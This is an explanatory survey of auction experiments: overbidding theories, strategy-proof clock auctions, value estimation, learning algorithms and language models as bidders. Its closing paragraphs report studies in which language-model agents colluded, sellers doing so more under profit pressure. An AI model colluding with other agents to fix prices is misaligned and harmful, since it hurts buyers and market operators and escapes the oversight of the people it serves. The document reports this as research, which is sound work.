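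Overbidding harmed efficiency less, because the students with the highest values still tended to bid the most. The bidder with the highest value won 82% of Kagel and Levin's first-price auctions and 79% of their second-price auctions.

### Why people overbid

The oldest explanation for high bids in first-price auctions is risk aversion. James Cox, Vernon Smith and James Walker developed it in *Theory and Individual Behavior of First-Price Auctions* (1988), allowing each bidder a different attitude to risk. In the simplest version, all n bidders have the same attitude, their values are spread evenly from zero up to the same maximum, and a profit of x gives each of them utility xʳ. The equilibrium bid is then

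b = (n − 1)/(n − 1 + r) × v

A risk-neutral bidder has r = 1. With five bidders, each offers 80% of their value if r is 1 and 89% if r is one-half. A bidder with r of one-half would accept a certain $2.50 instead of an even chance of $10 or nothing.

Risk aversion can't explain overbidding in second-price auctions, where truthful bidding is best whatever one's attitude to risk. Kagel and Levin also tested it with a third-price auction, which nobody uses outside a laboratory. The highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid, and the risk-neutral equilibrium is to bid *more* than one's value:

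b = (n − 1)/(n − 2) × v

Bidding above value is a gamble, because the winner profits if the third-highest bid is below their value and loses money if it is above. Risk-averse bidders should therefore bid less than the formula predicts. With five bidders, 61% of bids were below the formula's prediction, but with ten, 60% were above it, so risk aversion can explain at most part of the deviation.

Another possibility is that people dislike finding out that they could have won at a good price. Emel Filiz-Ozbay and Erkut Ozbay tested this in *Auctions with Anticipated Regret* (2007) by varying what bidders would learn after the auction. Bids were significantly higher among people who knew they would see the winning bid if they lost. People who knew they would see the second-highest bid if they won, and so how much they had overpaid, did not bid less. The information came too late to affect anyone's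 profit, so risk aversion alone doesn't predict a difference.

Theories of noisy best response assume that people make mistakes but avoid expensive ones. In a quantal response equilibrium, the probability of choosing bid b is proportional to

exp(λ × expected gain from b)

where a higher λ means fewer mistakes, and the expected gain takes other people's mistakes into account. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey tested this in 2002 with two auctions that had the same equilibrium but different penalties for overbidding. People bid more in the auction where overbidding was cheaper, as the theory predicts, but they overbid in both. Noise therefore seems to add to some other cause, such as risk aversion.

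Finally, bidders may think only a step or two ahead. In level-k models, a level-1 bidder chooses the best reply to rivals who bid at random, a level-2 bidder replies to level-1 bidders, and so on. The most popular experimental design makes this hard to test. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A level-1 bidder who expects a random bid in the same range maximises (v − b) × b, and so bids half of v, which is also the equilibrium bid. Level-2 bidders do the same. Level-k reasoning therefore can't explain overbidding in such an auction, and an experimenter who found equilibrium bids couldn't tell whether the bidders had reasoned their way to equilibrium.

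For second-price auctions, Kagel and Levin offer a simpler explanation. People may believe that bidding a little extra improves their chances of winning without much effect on the price, and they rarely learn otherwise from experience. With five bidders, the winner lost money in only a quarter of the auctions, so each student had about a 5% chance of losing money in a given round. Only 2 of 21 students bid exactly their value in all of the last five rounds.

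### Obviously strategy-proof auctions

People make smaller mistakes in ascending auctions, although with private values the best strategy is essentially the same as in a sealed second-price auction. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, offers a definition that separates the two. A strategy S is obviously dominant if, at any point h where an alternative S′ would first do something different,

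max u(S′ | h) ≤ min u(S | h)

An auction is obviously strategy-proof if every bidder has a strategy for which the best possible result of deviating is no better than the worst possible result of sticking to it. The best and worst are taken over everything that could still happen, including anything the other bidders might do.

Suppose a bidder values an item at $10 and the price in an ascending auction has reached $7. Quitting gains nothing, and staying in until $10 gains nothing at worst, so staying is obviously right. Once the price passes $10, staying can bring only a loss or nothing, so quitting is obviously right. In a sealed second-price auction, the best outcome of bidding $11 is to win at a price close to zero and gain almost $10, which is better than the worst outcome of bidding $10, which is to lose and gain nothing. Bidding $10 is still dominant, but to see this the bidder has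 to compare the two bids for each possible rival bid. Li proves that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly the ones that someone unable to make such comparisons could recognise as dominant.

Li tested the idea with 144 students at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of a sealed second-price auction, and the other half played ten of an ascending clock auction. Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3 and pay that amount on top. The table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone bid truthfully.

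| | Sealed bids | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar variant, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar variant, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

With truthful bidding, the winner of a standard auction would have gained about $4 on average, so the errors in the sealed auctions were larger than the profit at stake. The results also don't fit some of the theories above. Level-k reasoning predicts truthful bids in both formats, and Li's simulations of quantal response equilibrium suggest larger errors in the clock auction, but the errors were larger in the sealed auctions.

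Obviousness in Li's sense may not be what helps. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch introduced the features of a clock auction separately. Seeing a rising clock improved bidding, and so did learning when rivals dropped out. Letting bidders decide during the auction, instead of committing to a bid in advance, is what makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, but it made no significant further difference.

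Few auctions are obviously strategy-proof. Li shows that when each participant either wins or loses, as in a sale to buyers who each want one unit, an obviously strategy-proof mechanism has to be more or less a clock auction, though the price may move differently for each participant. *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2019) corrects a corner case of this theorem. The descending clock auction that the FCC used to buy television licences is obviously strategy-proof, at least for owners with only one station.

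### Package auctions in the laboratory

Bidders in package auctions must decide which packages to bid on as well as how much to offer. The equilibrium calculations for core-selecting auctions mostly leave out the choice of packages, because each bidder in the standard example wants only one.

In *Ascending Prices and Package Bidding* (2010), John Kagel, Yuanchuan Lien and Paul Milgrom studied what people do when there are more packages. They expected people to make only a few serious bids, and the experiments confirmed it. They also predicted fairly well in which settings the auction would work, by simulating automatic bidders that followed simple rules rather than solving for an equilibrium.

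In 2013, Martin Bichler, Pasha Shabalin and Jürgen Wolf compared the combinatorial clock auction with the older simultaneous multi-round auction, which sells each licence separately while all the prices rise together. Bidders in the combinatorial clock auction bid on only a fraction of the packages they valued. The clock auction raised less revenue than the multi-round auction in both of the markets tested, and was significantly less efficient in the more complex one.

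Missing bids are particularly damaging to core-selecting payments, which depend on what the losers offered. In the earlier example, two local bidders offered 6 and 8 for one licence each and paid 10 in total because a global bidder offered 10 for the pair. If the global bidder had not bid on the pair, the local bidders would have paid nothing.

### Inferring values from real bids

Outside the laboratory, researchers see bids but not values. Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong showed in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions* (2000) how to work backwards. If n bidders draw private values independently from the same distribution, the earlier two-bidder formula for inferring a value from a bid becomes

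v = b + B(b)/((n − 1) × B′(b))

where B(b) is again the probability that any one rival bids less than b. A researcher can estimate B(b) and its slope, B′(b), from the bids and then read off each value. There is no need to guess the prior or solve for the equilibrium. The method made it practical to estimate, for example, how much a different reserve price would have raised.

The method can't test whether bidders were in equilibrium, because it assumes that they were. Suppose a researcher observes many two-bidder auctions with bids spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. The formula doubles each bid, so the researcher concludes that values run from 0 to 1.2. But bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and who always bid 60% of their value, would produce the same bids. If that is how they bid, the researcher has overestimated every value by 20% and will recommend a reserve price of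 0.6, when the best one for a second-price auction is 0.5.

Some patterns of bids would contradict the assumption. If the formula assigned a lower value to a higher bid, no equilibrium of this kind could have produced the data. But bidders can make systematic mistakes, like always bidding 60% of their value, without creating a pattern like this.

Researchers can check the method by applying it to laboratory bids, where the bidders' true values are known. Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu did this in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?* (2005), comparing several models of behaviour. They recovered the values reasonably well when they assumed equilibrium with risk-averse bidders, and less well when they assumed equilibrium with risk-neutral ones. This is encouraging for structural estimation, though students bidding for small sums may not behave like companies bidding for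 contracts.

### Field tests where costs are known

A stronger test needs independent information about what winning is worth. Electricity markets provide it, because the cost of running a power station depends mainly on its fuel and efficiency, and outsiders can estimate both. Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller used such data in *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2008) to study the Texas spot market, where companies submitted hourly schedules of how much power they would sell at each price.

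Anyone who knows a company's costs and its rivals' bids can calculate the company's most profitable bid schedule. Suppose a company can generate power for $30 per megawatt-hour, and each extra megawatt it sells lowers the market price by 10 cents. Its markup should equal the number of megawatts it sells times those 10 cents, so its best price is $40 if it sells 100 megawatts and $31 if it sells 10. A company with little to sell should therefore bid close to its cost.

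Hortaçsu and Puller found that companies with a lot at stake bid close to this benchmark, but small companies submitted schedules that were much too steep. The small companies demanded large price increases before selling a little more power, so they missed profitable sales. This is probably because good bidding requires staff and software, which are worth paying for only if a company trades enough power.

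This is good evidence that experienced bidders with large stakes respond well to their competition, but weaker evidence for equilibrium, which requires every bidder to respond well. The large companies were reacting to rivals who were making mistakes, and an analyst who assumed equilibrium would have expected the small companies to sell more power than they did.

Alcobendas and Zeithammer ran a similar test on display ads, using bids from before the switch to first-price rules as the independent measure of value. The bids for most ads in their sample did not match the equilibrium prediction, even though advertising auctions give bidders far more practice than most markets do.

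### Software that learns to bid

Bidding programs in display advertising usually lack data on how many rivals they face or what those rivals' values are, so they can't calculate an equilibrium and have to learn from experience. Researchers disagree about whether this leads to equilibrium bids.

In 2022, Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz simulated programs that used Q-learning, a popular method from machine learning. Such a program keeps a score Q(b) for every possible bid. It usually makes the bid with the highest score and occasionally tries one at random. When a bid earns a profit of r, the program updates that bid's score:

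Q(b) ← (1 − α) × Q(b) + α × (r + γ × highest score)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and γ sets how much weight it gives to future profits. In first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions, pairs of these programs settled on bids well below equilibrium, as if they had agreed not to compete. Telling the programs the winning bid after each first-price auction made them more competitive.

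*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* reproduces the low bids but finds that they depend on details of the programs. Two bidders value an item at 1 and can bid in steps of 0.05, so in equilibrium both bid 0.90 or both bid 0.95. Banchio and Skrzypacz had started every score at 100, higher than any bid could earn, which makes a program try every bid at first. The programs reached equilibrium when their scores started at zero and they kept experimenting at a constant rate. Giving less weight to future profits, adding bidders or using different settings for the two programs also raised the bids.

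Mixing different kinds of program had a similar effect. Exp3 is a standard algorithm that picks bids at random and favours those that have earned more. Two Exp3 programs reached equilibrium quickly, and a Q-learning program facing an Exp3 program reached it more slowly. Most other combinations of common algorithms also ended in equilibrium, although bids stayed below it in a few pairings with Q-learning. In a harder test, three Exp3 programs drew new values in every auction, and over ten million auctions their bids came to match the Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

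These results make accidental collusion look like an exception, at least in simulations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reaches a similar view of the wider literature. Most experiments that find collusion use Q-learning, and there is little evidence that companies commonly use it to set prices. But simulated markets stay the same for as long as the programs need to learn, whereas real advertisers come and go. A program that eventually reaches equilibrium in a simulation may spend much of its time in a real market still adjusting to these changes.

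Low bids can also be equilibrium bids for software with a different goal. Advertisers often give an agency a fixed budget and judge it by the return on investment, (v − p)/p, instead of the profit, v − p. A second-price auction is still strategy-proof for such a bidder. In a first-price auction, paying less improves the return so much that the bidder shades far more. With two bidders, values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a reserve price of 0.05, the equilibrium bid is

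b = v/(1 + ln(v/0.05))

At a value of 0.8, this bidder offers 0.21, while one that maximises profit would offer 0.40. Anyone who assumed the software maximised profit would take a bid of 0.21 as a sign of collusion.

Revenue also depends on the bidders' goals. When one or both of two bidders maximise return on investment, a first-price auction raises less than a second-price auction. In a simulation where only one did, switching from second-price to first-price rules reduced revenue by 30%. An analyst therefore has to find out what bidding software is designed to maximise before using equilibrium to predict its bids.

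### Language models as bidders

Companies are also building bidding agents on large language models, which can read an auction's rules and reason about them before their first bid. Shah and colleagues tested five models by having three copies of the same model bid against one another. They told each copy its value and instructed it to maximise expected profit. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's small Llama 3 8B. Only GPT-5 mini is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering.

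The table gives each model's average deviation from theory in percent, next to the reconstructed figures for people. The two common-value rows cover auctions in which the item is worth the same to everyone and each bidder sees only a rough clue to its value. Their benchmark is calculated differently, so they aren't comparable with the private-value rows.

| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5 mini |
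|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 38.2 | 0.1 |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 54.9 | 0.2 |
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 30.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 32.3 | 14.8 |

With private values, GPT-5 mini bid almost exactly as theory predicts, and far more accurately than people do. But this was an easy case, because values were spread evenly, all the bidders were alike, and the equilibrium bid, two-thirds of one's value, is a standard textbook result. The same model made substantial errors when the item had a common value. In auctions with unequal bidders or package bids, researchers need special software to find the equilibrium, and nobody has yet shown that a language model can find it.

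The first-price auction was harder than the second-price auction for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as it is for people, but their mistakes differed. In private-value second-price auctions, about 92% of people's wrong bids were too high, while 81% of GPT-4o's were too low. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o bid similarly under both rules, offering 82% of its value in first-price auctions and 88% in second-price auctions. The equilibrium bids for three bidders are 67% and 100%.

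GPT-4o responded to some rules as people do. In Shah and colleagues' imitation of eBay, the winner made its decisive bid in the last period in 63% of auctions with a fixed closing time. The share fell to 7% under a rule that extended the auction after a late bid, as on Amazon's early auction site.

Zhu and colleagues also tested ways of helping older models bid truthfully in a second-price auction, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Values ranged from $0 to $49. Replacing sealed bids with an ascending clock reduced average underbidding in all four models, from $5.30 to $0.30 for Gemma. Laying out what would happen for each possible rival bid cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.29. Asking the models to think about what their opponents would do raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. Opponents' behavior doesn't affect the best bid in a strategy-proof auction,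 and thinking about it seems to have encouraged the models to bid as if they were in a first-price auction.

Newer models rarely need this help. In the same second-price auction, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed their true value by an average of only three cents. But when Zhu and colleagues kept the same rule and described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. It often mistook the auction for a first-price one and correctly worked out the equilibrium for those rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models still bid truthfully. Zhu and colleagues didn't test these four models under first-price rules, and stronger models have since come out.

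Reasoning models can still bid badly. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested six small open models, including versions of Qwen3 and Phi-4, on choosing a bid from a menu. The scenarios came from eBay closing prices and a simulated advertising market, and each had a known best answer. The models sometimes chose a different bid even when their own written calculations ranked the best one first, and their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu. Part of the problem was how the researchers asked for the answer. Phi-4-mini's score rose from 42% to 84% when they first closed the reasoning part of its output.

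Language models may also depart from equilibrium on purpose when they meet the same rivals repeatedly. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents played a bidding game for ten rounds at a time, with instructions to signal cooperation by bidding less than the equilibrium amount. One soon cut its bid from 2 to 0.1, the other went down to 0.2, and they eventually settled on the outcome that was best for them jointly. This shows that the agents can cooperate when instructed to, but not that they would do so without instructions.

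*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) is more worrying for market operators. It describes a market in which language models acted as both buyers and sellers, and a trade took place whenever a buyer's bid met a seller's asking price. The sellers colluded sooner and more extensively when they were under pressure to increase profit. Using different models as sellers did not reliably prevent the collusion.
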